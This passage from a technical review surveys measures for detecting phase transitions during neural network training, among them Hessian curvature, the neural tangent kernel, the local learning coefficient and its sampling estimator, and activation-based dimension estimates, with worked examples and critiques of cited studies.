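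The 2026 paper adds a modular addition transformer, where $\alpha$ moved in the opposite direction. It was close to 2 at peak accuracy and then rose, reaching 3.1 in one layer, so someone watching for $\alpha$ to fall below 2 would have missed the collapse. The fit was unreliable in this network because the heavy tail covered almost the whole distribution.

Prakash and Martin now treat $\alpha$ as a secondary signal and rely mainly on "correlation traps". To find them, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy its structure, and look for eigenvalues far larger than random-matrix theory allows. Traps appeared during the collapse on both tasks, but they also appeared in an MNIST run with weight decay where test accuracy fell only slightly, so a trap does not show that a severe collapse is under way.

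The weight norm clearly affects whether and when a network groks, but it is much less useful for dating the transition, because it can fall, rise or, as in the parity matching runs, barely move. It can also change when there is no transition. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, both norms rose throughout training even though learning was smooth.

### Gradients and curvature

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss would change with each weight, and the gradient norm is its L2 norm. It has a simple connection with the loss curve. For plain gradient descent with very small steps,

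$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2,$$

so the gradient norm peaks exactly where the training loss falls fastest. This is the inflection that Hu and colleagues use to define a phase transition. In the two-weight example from the previous section, where the product $ab$ has to reach 1, the norm starts at 0.014, peaks at 0.54 when the product reaches one third, and returns to zero. The gradient norm therefore adds little to a training-loss curve, and it has no particular reason to peak during circuit formation, when the training loss is flat. A related measure looks at how gradients differ between examples. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance matrix rises steadily early in training and then oscillates.

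Curvature describes how the gradient itself changes. The Hessian has the entries

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, which many papers call the sharpness. Its trace is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The two can disagree, because negative curvature in one direction cancels positive curvature in another. In the two-weight example with $a=b$, they go as follows:

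| Product $ab$ | Eigenvalues | Largest | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

Over the same smooth transition, the trace rises steadily while the largest eigenvalue first halves and then quadruples.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian $H$ with a trillion entries, so researchers don't compute the whole matrix. They multiply it by a vector $v$ instead, which doesn't require storing $H$ and takes a few times as much computation as a gradient. Repeating the multiplication and rescaling the vector each time gives the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. To estimate the trace, they fill $v$ with random entries of ±1 and average $v^{T}Hv$ over several draws. These methods still take much more computation than summing squared weights, and *Leap+Verify* (2026) lists the computation needed for Hessians as a drawback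 of earlier phase-detection methods.

The transition most closely associated with sharpness occurs early. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues review, the largest eigenvalue grows while the loss falls smoothly, and then fluctuates around a threshold. The threshold follows from the size of the training steps. In a direction with curvature $h$, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the step overshoots so far that the distance grows. With a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is 20, and with 0.01 it is 200. Reaching it marks a change in how the optimizer behaves, and it need not coincide with any new ability. A scheduled cut in the learning rate can also move the sharpness, which an analyst might mistake for a phase boundary. (The Hessian has a further weakness. It records zero curvature both for a direction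 in which the loss never changes and for one in which it rises as a fourth power. The local learning coefficient, in the next section, distinguishes them.)

The Fisher information trace measures how sensitive a network's predicted probabilities are to its weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\,\lVert\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\rVert^2.$$

The answer $y$ comes from the network's own predictions, so the calculation needs inputs but no labels. With two possible answers, the inner average equals $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the probability of one answer and $z$ is the difference between the two logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$, so the trace may fall only because the network has become confident.

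Researchers have linked the Fisher trace to critical learning periods. In the original work on these periods, Achille and colleagues found that poor-quality data early in training caused permanent damage, while further training could repair the damage if the same data came later. The Fisher information also rose rapidly early in training, then fell. The evidence for the critical period is strong because the researchers tested it by changing the data. The claim that a peak in the Fisher trace would locate such a period in another network needs separate evidence.

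### The empirical neural tangent kernel

When a network trains on one example, its outputs on other examples change too. The empirical neural tangent kernel records these effects for every pair of examples. For a network with a single output $f(x)$,

$$\Theta_{ij}=\left\langle\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w},\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w}\right\rangle.$$

A large positive entry means that an update which raises the output on $x_j$ also raises it on $x_i$. The trace $\sum_i\Theta_{ii}$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to updates overall. To get the entropy, one divides the kernel's eigenvalues by their sum and calculates

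$$S=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i.$$

Entropy is low when one pattern of change dominates across the examples, and high when the network can adjust its outputs in many independent ways.

Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, tracked the entropy and the trace in networks ranging from small image models to a transformer for Ancient Greek. In most cases the entropy fell early in training, along with the loss. They call this *compression*. The entropy then rose in larger networks, which they call *structure formation*, but stayed low in small ones. The point where it starts to rise may mark a phase boundary, but they did not compare it with a known transition. The trace is less promising for detecting transitions. It grew to very large values over training, often as the loss improved.

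Zhou and colleagues compare kernels from two checkpoints using the kernel distance, which they define as one minus the cosine similarity between the two matrices. It is zero when the kernels differ only by a constant factor. They trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and later the distance between nearby checkpoints fell to a low value but did not reach zero. The distance from fixed checkpoints at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations increased for a while and then levelled off. The kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of directions, which they call the *cone effect*.

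Zhou and colleagues tested the same boundary by disturbing the weights. At iteration $t_0$ they copied a network, changed the copy's weights by about $10^{-7}$, and trained both networks on identical batches. When $t_0$ came early in training, the two networks later gave different answers on many test images, and a barrier of high loss separated them. When $t_0$ came later, they stayed close together. The switch came at about 2,500 iterations for VGG-16 and between 100 and 500 for ResNet-20, at about the same time as the rapid change in the kernel ended. They call the switch an *inflection point*, meaning a change in the direction the weights travel, not a bend in the loss curve.

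This is better evidence than a kernel curve alone, because an intervention and a measurement give consistent results. But the networks were still learning something useful in the "stable" phase after the boundary. When a linear approximation that freezes the kernel replaced ordinary training, test performance was generally better the later the switch, even after 2,000 iterations. All of these experiments use image classification, and the disturbance test requires extra training from every checkpoint examined.

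### Rescaling a network without changing it

Since a ReLU unit alters only negative numbers, which it sets to zero, multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing the next layer's weights by 10 then cancels the change exactly. Take the two-layer network

$$f(x)=b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+d)$$

with two training examples, $x=1$ and $x=2$, whose correct answers are 1 and 2. It fits them perfectly with $a=1$, $d=0$ and $b=1$. It also does so with $a=10$, $d=0$ and $b=0.1$, and the two versions agree on every other input. Using half the sum of squared errors as the loss gives these values:

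| Measure | $a=1$, $b=1$ | $a=10$, $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of all the weights | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| Average spectral norm | 1 | 5.05 |
| L1/L2 and effective rank of each layer | 1 | 1 |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 500.1 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 11.8 | 500.1 |
| Fisher trace | 6 | 250.0 |
| Tangent-kernel trace | 12 | 500.1 |
| Tangent-kernel entropy | 0.074 | 0.00005 |
| Gradient norm, if the correct answers were 2 and 4 | 7.7 | 50.0 |

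(The Fisher trace treats each output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. The gradient norm needs different answers because it is zero when the network fits perfectly.)

Curvature changes because the same small step in a weight now has a different effect. When $b$ is 0.1, adding 0.01 to it changes every output by 10%, whereas the same step from $b=1$ changes them by 1%. The kernel's entropy changes because the second layer now dominates the kernel. Kernel distance can change too, because the cosine removes only a factor common to the whole kernel.

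The L1/L2 ratio, effective rank and $\alpha$ pass the test in a network of any width when a whole layer is multiplied by one number, because that number cancels out of all three. They fail when each hidden unit is rescaled by its own factor. For example, a layer with two hidden units and singular values of 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2. Multiplying the weights into one unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the layer's singular values to 10 and 1, which lowers the effective rank to 1.2.

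The objection rules out comparing raw values between networks, for example by declaring that a sharpness above 50 means poor generalization. It matters less within one run, because training does not usually multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10. For a ReLU network like this one, gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay keeps the difference between the layers' sums of squares constant (here $a^2+d^2-b^2$). It therefore cannot only rescale the layers, and a change in sharpness from one checkpoint to the next must come with some other change in the weights.

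Real training departs from those conditions. Weight decay gradually removes any difference between the layers' sums of squares. With the learning rate and decay from the grokking example, but plain gradient descent, the difference would halve about every 346 steps. Norms and curvature could therefore drift early in a run just because the layers started out unbalanced. AdamW scales each weight's gradient separately, so the difference is no longer guaranteed to stay constant. Layer normalization also lets the weights change scale, since multiplying all the weights and biases that feed a normalization layer by the same positive number has almost no effect on that layer's output.

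In a ReLU network without normalization, researchers can test whether a jump in sharpness came from a change in the relative scale of the layers. They copy each checkpoint, rescale the copy so that its layers have equal norms, confirm that its outputs are the same, and recompute the sharpness. If the jump disappears in the rescaled copies, the change in relative scale caused it. A jump that remains has some other cause, possibly a change in the learning rate.

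## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can change near a given solution without raising the loss much. It is the complexity penalty in singular learning theory's account of the Bayesian posterior. The LLC distinguishes between kinds of flatness even when the Hessian is zero for all of them, and rescaling a network's layers without changing its outputs doesn't affect it. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a realistic network, so researchers estimate it by sampling, and the estimates depend on how they set up the sampler.

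### Volume and degeneracy

Take a local minimum $w^*$ and allow the loss to exceed its value there by up to $\epsilon$. Some volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights stays within that limit, and it shrinks as the limit tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ that describes how fast it shrinks:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\quad\text{as }\epsilon\to 0,$$

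where $c$ is a constant. (Some minima need an extra factor, a power of $-\log\epsilon$, which leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.)

With one weight, the volume is a width. If the loss is $w^4$, it stays below $\epsilon$ when $\lvert w\rvert<\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. The table compares this with other powers, and with a weight that has no effect on the loss and can move anywhere between −1 and 1.

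| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width at $\epsilon=0.01$ | Width at $\epsilon=0.0001$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| $w^6$ | 0 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1/6 |
| constant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Hessian is zero in the last three rows, but the LLC is different in each. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum, where more of the nearby weights have almost the same loss. Curvature itself has no effect on the LLC. For example, a loss of $100w^2$ has a second derivative of 200 and one tenth the width of $w^2$, but its width still shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$.

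When several weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to the LLC add. If each of a network's $d$ weights contributes a $w^2$ term to the loss, the LLC is $d/2$, so twice the LLC can be thought of as an effective number of parameters. The contributions don't simply add when weights interact. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ has an LLC of 1/4, less than the 1/2 that a single independent quadratic weight contributes.

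The two versions of the small ReLU network at the end of the previous section computed the same function, but the Hessian trace was 12 in one and 500.1 in the other. The two training examples fix the slope and the intercept, which are two combinations of the network's three weights, and leave one direction free. The LLC of the training loss is therefore 1 in both versions. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC the same. Such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which alters $c$ but not the exponent.

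The LLC also has an interpretation in terms of information. Each time one halves the permitted error, specifying the weights precisely enough takes about $\lambda$ more bits. This is complexity *for a particular network design*, and it need not match the complexity of the rule that the network learns. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

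Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. The identity function is far simpler to describe, but in this model its LLC is 1/2 and the lookup table's is 1/16, because $w^8$ hardly changes near $w=0$. They expect such mismatches to be less common in real networks, whose weights do more than mix two ready-made functions, but have not proved it.

### Free energy and the preferred solution

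In Bayesian learning, the free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the total probability it receives before normalization. The posterior favours regions with low free energy. Around a minimum $w^*$, with $n$ training examples and an average training loss of $L_n$, the free energy is approximately

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but an LLC 20 higher. The lower loss reduces its relative free energy by $0.01n$, and the higher LLC increases it by $20\log n$.

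| Examples $n$ | Gain from lower loss | Penalty for higher LLC | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | simpler |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about equal |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | more complex |

The odds change quickly around the crossover because a difference in free energy is a difference in *log* probability. By the formula, the simpler solution is about 1,100 times as probable as the more complex one at 19,000 examples, but at 21,000 the more complex one is about 57,000 times as probable. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which could move the crossover. This is a Bayesian phase transition, so the formula doesn't predict when gradient descent will move from one solution to the other.

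### How the estimator works

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample weights around a checkpoint and measure how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's. The procedure has four steps.

1. Record the checkpoint's weights $w^*$ and its loss $L_n(w^*)$.

2. Define a probability distribution over nearby weights:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

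The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly. The theoretically recommended value is $\beta=1/\log n$. The second term, with localization strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

3. Draw samples from this distribution by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the weights by

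$$\Delta w=-\frac{s}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right]+\text{noise},$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch of examples and $s$ is both the step size and the variance of the noise. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore.

4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by $n\beta$:

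$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\right].$$

With 100,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 8,700, so an average excess loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of 87. The one-weight examples show why the estimate recovers the exponent. If the loss is $w^4$ and localization is negligible, the average excess loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/6 for $w^6$.

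### Calibration

The sampler's settings can change the result considerably. Lau and colleagues find the step size the most important. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it blow up altogether. They recommend calculating an acceptance probability, a standard check on numerical error in sampling, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their paper advises *increasing* the step size when acceptance falls below this range. That contradicts its own explanation, under which a smaller step is the remedy.)

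The chain of samples also has to be long enough for its loss to level off. Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still drifting upward, even slowly, the coefficient may be seriously underestimated. They discard the samples drawn before the loss levels off, which were the first 90% of each chain in their main experiments.

If the localization strength $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can move to a region with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too large, the pull towards the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the LLC to follow a transformer as it learns to sort, describes the aim as sampling a region large enough to capture the minimum but too small to include neighbouring minima, though the extent of that region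 is unknown in a real network.

The best check on the estimator comes from deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known from theory. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinearity such as ReLU between them. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of them, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and the estimates matched the theory closely. The estimates remained accurate when the researchers first had to find a minimum by training. But the step size and chain length needed retuning as the networks grew, and some chains still diverged. Theory gives no exact values for networks like the transformers in this literature.

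Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found a less reassuring result in a simpler model. The LLC of a polynomial should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates, for degrees up to 1,000, were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower range. The sampler's limited resolution is a likelier cause than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials become identical on a restricted range, since two different polynomials cannot agree at every point of an interval. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^{50}$ never exceeds $10^{-15}$, so its coefficient can change greatly with almost no effect on the loss. The sampler therefore finds a flat direction, even though the coefficient contributes a full 1/2 to the LLC in theory.

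Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates between similar networks rather than relying on their absolute values. They compared ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) were each associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even where the training losses had all fallen to zero.

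### Estimates during training

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025) applies the estimator throughout training anyway, to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression. With strong enough localization, the estimates were stable at every stage of training. The paper calls the theoretical reason for this an open problem.

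Localization helps because it limits how far the sampler can go downhill. Suppose that the loss falls with a constant slope $g$ in some direction. In the idealized distribution, this direction adds

$$-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}$$

to the estimate, so a larger $\gamma$ makes the error smaller. But it also distorts the directions that do have a minimum. A direction with curvature $h$ should contribute 1/2 whatever the value of $h$. With localization it contributes

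$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues replaced the standard $n\beta$ with a much smaller value based on the batch size, about 21.7, and report $\gamma=100$. With these settings, directions with curvature 1, 10 and 100 contribute 0.09, 0.34 and 0.48 respectively. Settings that allow estimation where the loss still has a slope therefore make the estimate depend on curvature, even though the true LLC does not. The estimated LLC could rise because curvature increased in directions that already contributed to it, with no change in degeneracy.

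*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different way of measuring volume, criticizes the localizing term as ad hoc when the network is far from a minimum. It also objects to the amount of sampling required. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, and the whole curve took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU. With fewer chains, other runs took about two hours each on a different type of processor. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

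Given these objections, the curve can't be read as an exact record of the theoretical LLC. It could still be a useful signal if its changes coincide with changes in the network, which Hoogland and colleagues tested.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues expected the estimated LLC to level off briefly between changes, so they placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the curve. A later section covers the rules for placing them. They divided the language model's training into five stages. The model had only attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and learned to predict the next token on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text.

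| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses position and learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | forms previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | forms induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing significant found |

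For LM1, the researchers counted how often each token followed each other token in the training data and compared the network's predictions with these frequencies. The two matched most closely around the end of LM1, after which the network began to use more context. Setting its position information to zero barely changed its loss in LM1 but raised it from LM2 onwards. In LM2, its predictions also improved more for common sequences of three and four tokens than they did overall.

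During the next two stages, LM3 and LM4, the network forms an induction circuit, which lets it continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" before, the circuit helps the network predict "ley" when "Durs" appears again. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, the units that select which earlier positions the network reads from. A previous-token head looks at the token immediately before the current one, and an induction head looks back to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Hoogland and colleagues measured both behaviours on random sequences of tokens. Previous-token attention rose during LM3 and LM4 in the two first-layer heads that joined the circuit, and the two induction heads in the second layer developed during LM4. Over the same period, the network became better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, which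 shows that it was using more context.

The induction circuit is the most convincing part of this evidence, because earlier work by Olsson and colleagues had already described it and how to detect it. The rest is weaker because Hoogland and colleagues divided the run first and then looked for developments in each stage, and a network that is still learning will change in some way during almost any long interval. The boundaries also don't correspond neatly to the start of each mechanism. For example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns or the network's outputs measurably showed this.

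Training went through LM1 to LM4 with all five seeds, so the pattern is not specific to one run. Three seeds had extra boundaries within LM5, where the estimates are noisy and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions.

The LLC estimates also look too small. The LLC rose by 57.7 over the run. If each constrained direction contributed 1/2, the network would have gained only about 115 constrained directions among its 3 million parameters, which is implausibly few for a model that learned so much about text. Strong localization and the small $n\beta$ are a likely cause. The timing of the changes may still be informative, but the estimates are not a count of the parameters in use.

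### Stages in which the LLC falls

The second transformer receives a list of examples $(x,y)$, where each $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus some noise. The weights differ from list to list, so the network has to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next $y$. The LLC curve again showed five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
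|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts close to zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns to use the earlier examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | gets worse on them still; more weights collapse |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing significant found |

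Predicting zero is the best strategy for a network that ignores the earlier examples, because the hidden weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Hoogland and colleagues found that the average squared prediction fell during LR1 and reached its minimum slightly after the stage ended. In LR2 the network learned to infer the hidden weights. Both boundaries of LR2 are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC adds little there.

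The LLC adds more in LR3 and LR4, when it falls by 56.4 while the loss barely moves. During these stages the network improved slightly on typical inputs and got worse on inputs much larger than those in its training data. Many of the weights in its final normalization layer also went to zero, so its prediction depended on only a handful of internal values. Changes to many other weights then made no difference to the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they haven't shown how much.

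These stages don't fit the Bayesian crossover. In the earlier example, the posterior moved to a solution with a lower loss and a *higher* LLC once there was enough data to justify the complexity. During LR3 and LR4, both the loss and the LLC fell, so both terms in the free energy favour the later solution at every $n$ above 1, ignoring the smaller terms and assuming the estimates are accurate. The network reached that solution late because gradient descent took time to find it, a delay the free-energy formula doesn't describe. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of network development don't account for these stages. They use the Bayesian theory to motivate their method and call for experiments that test whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the network.

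The stages were very similar in all five seeds, but it is doubtful that the LLC really changed in the last one, LR5. When the researchers repeated the sampling with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the estimates averaged about 4.2, which is more than the rise of 3.56 during LR5. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are well above this noise.

### Comparison with Hessian statistics

Hoogland and colleagues also computed the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue for the same regression transformer. Both statistics rose with the LLC at the start of LR2, but began to fall at around step 20,000 while the LLC kept rising. The LLC and the Hessian statistics all fell early in LR3, and the Hessian statistics started rising again at around step 120,000. By Hoogland and colleagues' count, the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

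A few directions of very steep curvature dominate the trace and the largest eigenvalue, so these measures can miss a change spread over many flatter directions. This plausibly explains the difference, and it fits the collapse of weights in LR3 and LR4.

However, the score of one out of four exaggerates the Hessian's weakness, because the four boundaries came from the LLC curve. A fair test would compare both curves with boundaries identified without using either one. The loss of accuracy on large inputs gives some independent support for LR3, but the comparison covers only one kind of network. It also does not show whether the turn in curvature at step 20,000 marks a real change that the LLC missed.

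Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the LLC scales better. They found that the compute needed to estimate it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the size of the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. But the trace and largest eigenvalue don't require the full matrix (see the previous section). Estimating the LLC can easily take more compute than estimating either of them, since the regression transformer needed 10 chains of 5,000 steps at every checkpoint.

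### Modular addition

The LLC should be well suited to detecting grokking. The training loss is close to zero both when the network has memorized the answers and after it has generalized, so the two solutions differ in free energy mainly through their complexity. If the memorizing solution has a higher LLC, the posterior should favour the generalizing one, and the estimated LLC should fall as the network generalizes.

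Estimates on fully trained networks support the first part of this. A hackathon project in October 2023 trained small networks on modular addition with different moduli $p$. According to Lakkapragada, the LLC of networks that generalized grew in proportion to $p$. For networks that had to memorize a random table, it grew roughly in proportion to $p^2$, as does the number of entries in the table. The estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical values.

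The curve over training was much less clear. To handle checkpoints that were not minima, the participants stopped the sampler from moving along the direction of the initial gradient. They reported that the estimates followed the validation loss and reflected the switch from memorization to generalization. A reader of their write-up replied that he or she couldn't pinpoint from the curve where generalization began. The estimate did start to rise faster at about that time, but the falling training loss could explain the rise equally well. One would also expect the estimate to fall if the network were replacing a complex solution with a simpler one.

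Lakkapragada tried to predict how long grokking takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. By analogy, the number of steps between memorization and generalization might depend exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and estimated the LLC of each before and after grokking. Among the 168 networks that grokked, the logarithm of the delay was only weakly related to the change in free energy.

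Even the direction of this relationship is hard to interpret. The paper's formula predicts an upward slope, but Lakkapragada counts the downward slope in the results as support for it. The analogy with chemistry is also incomplete, because a reaction's barrier lies between its start and end, and measuring the free energy at those two points doesn't reveal the barrier's height. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

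A second experiment used 60 of the small networks that arrange their inputs as polygons. The slope was upward, but it became downward when a cruder method was used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada calls this experiment inconclusive and the evidence as a whole mixed. The modular addition experiment also can't show whether the LLC would *locate* grokking, because it has only two estimates per run, and Lakkapragada used accuracy to decide which came before the transition and which after.

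## Measures computed from internal representations

Nanda and colleagues' network had to change how it represented numbers internally to form its rotation circuit, and it did so while both of its ordinary loss curves were flat. A measure of the network's internal values might reveal such a change as it happens. Most of these measures need only one pass of a fixed set of inputs through each checkpoint, so they take far less compute than an LLC estimate. They also give the same result for any two sets of weights that produce the same internal values. Choosing a summary is difficult because a layer produces thousands of numbers, and any single summary discards most of the information in them.

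### Collecting activations

An activation is the number that one unit of a network produces for one input. Researchers choose $n$ inputs and a layer with $d$ units, run every input through a checkpoint, and store the layer's activations in an $n \times d$ matrix $A$. Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so the matrix describes a cloud of $n$ points. If the inputs are the same at every checkpoint, any change in the cloud must come from the network.

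A transformer layer produces a separate set of values for each position in the text, so researchers also have to pick one position or average over several. For modular addition, the natural choice is the last position, where the network produces its answer.

### PCA effective dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the cloud varies most. Researchers subtract each column's average and compute the variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ along these directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. PCA effective dimension estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. It has two common formulas, the participation ratio and the exponential of the spectral entropy:

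$$D_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad D_{\text{ent}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\quad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both formulas give $k$. Otherwise they disagree, so an effective dimension is hard to interpret without its formula. For the variances 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is $36/18=2.0$. The shares of variance are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which have an entropy of 0.868, so the second formula gives $e^{0.868}\approx 2.38$. Counting the directions needed to reach 90% of the variance gives 3. The effective rank of a weight matrix has the same form as the participation ratio but uses singular values, so singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give 2.67.

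The choice between the participation ratio and its entropy version can also affect when a transition appears to occur. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4, and the variances of ten others grow from zero to 0.1 each. The participation ratio rises from 1 to 1.55, while the entropy version rises from 1 to 2.61. The entropy version responds more to weak directions, so it may show the start of a change earlier, but it also responds more to noise.

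In modular addition, the effective dimension should fall when the network arranges its numbers on circles. If each of the 113 numbers starts as a vector of 128 random values, the participation ratio, which measures effective dimension, is about 60. Five circles of equal size take up two dimensions each, so the ratio falls to 10. It would stay at 10 if the network then replaced one frequency with another. Rotating all the vectors together wouldn't change it either.

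### Nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension

A circle takes up two directions, but one number is enough to specify a position on it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally, so a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a PCA effective dimension of 2. A standard way of estimating it is TwoNN, from Facco, D'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point $x_i$ it uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. One version of the formula is

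$$D_{\text{NN}}=\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

This works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly farther than the first. If points are spread evenly at random, the chance that it is more than twice as far is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions. The logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, where $d$ is now the intrinsic dimension, so the formula inverts that average to estimate $d$.

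TwoNN is exact in theory for uniformly distributed data, and using only two neighbours makes it less sensitive to curvature and uneven density. Noise can distort the estimate by giving a flat sheet of points some thickness, so that it looks two-dimensional at a distance but three-dimensional up close. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, where neighbours are farther apart and the thickness matters less. Software implementations also differ. R Documentation's *twonn* lists maximum-likelihood, linear-fit and Bayesian versions, and scikit-dimension's *Source code for skdim.id._TwoNN* has a setting that discards a fraction of the largest distances.

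TwoNN could fail on modular addition. If a network spaced its 113 numbers evenly round a circle, each number's two nearest neighbours would be equally far away. The ratio of those distances would always be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and the estimated dimension would be infinite. Real representations are less regular, but TwoNN becomes less reliable as they approach even spacing.

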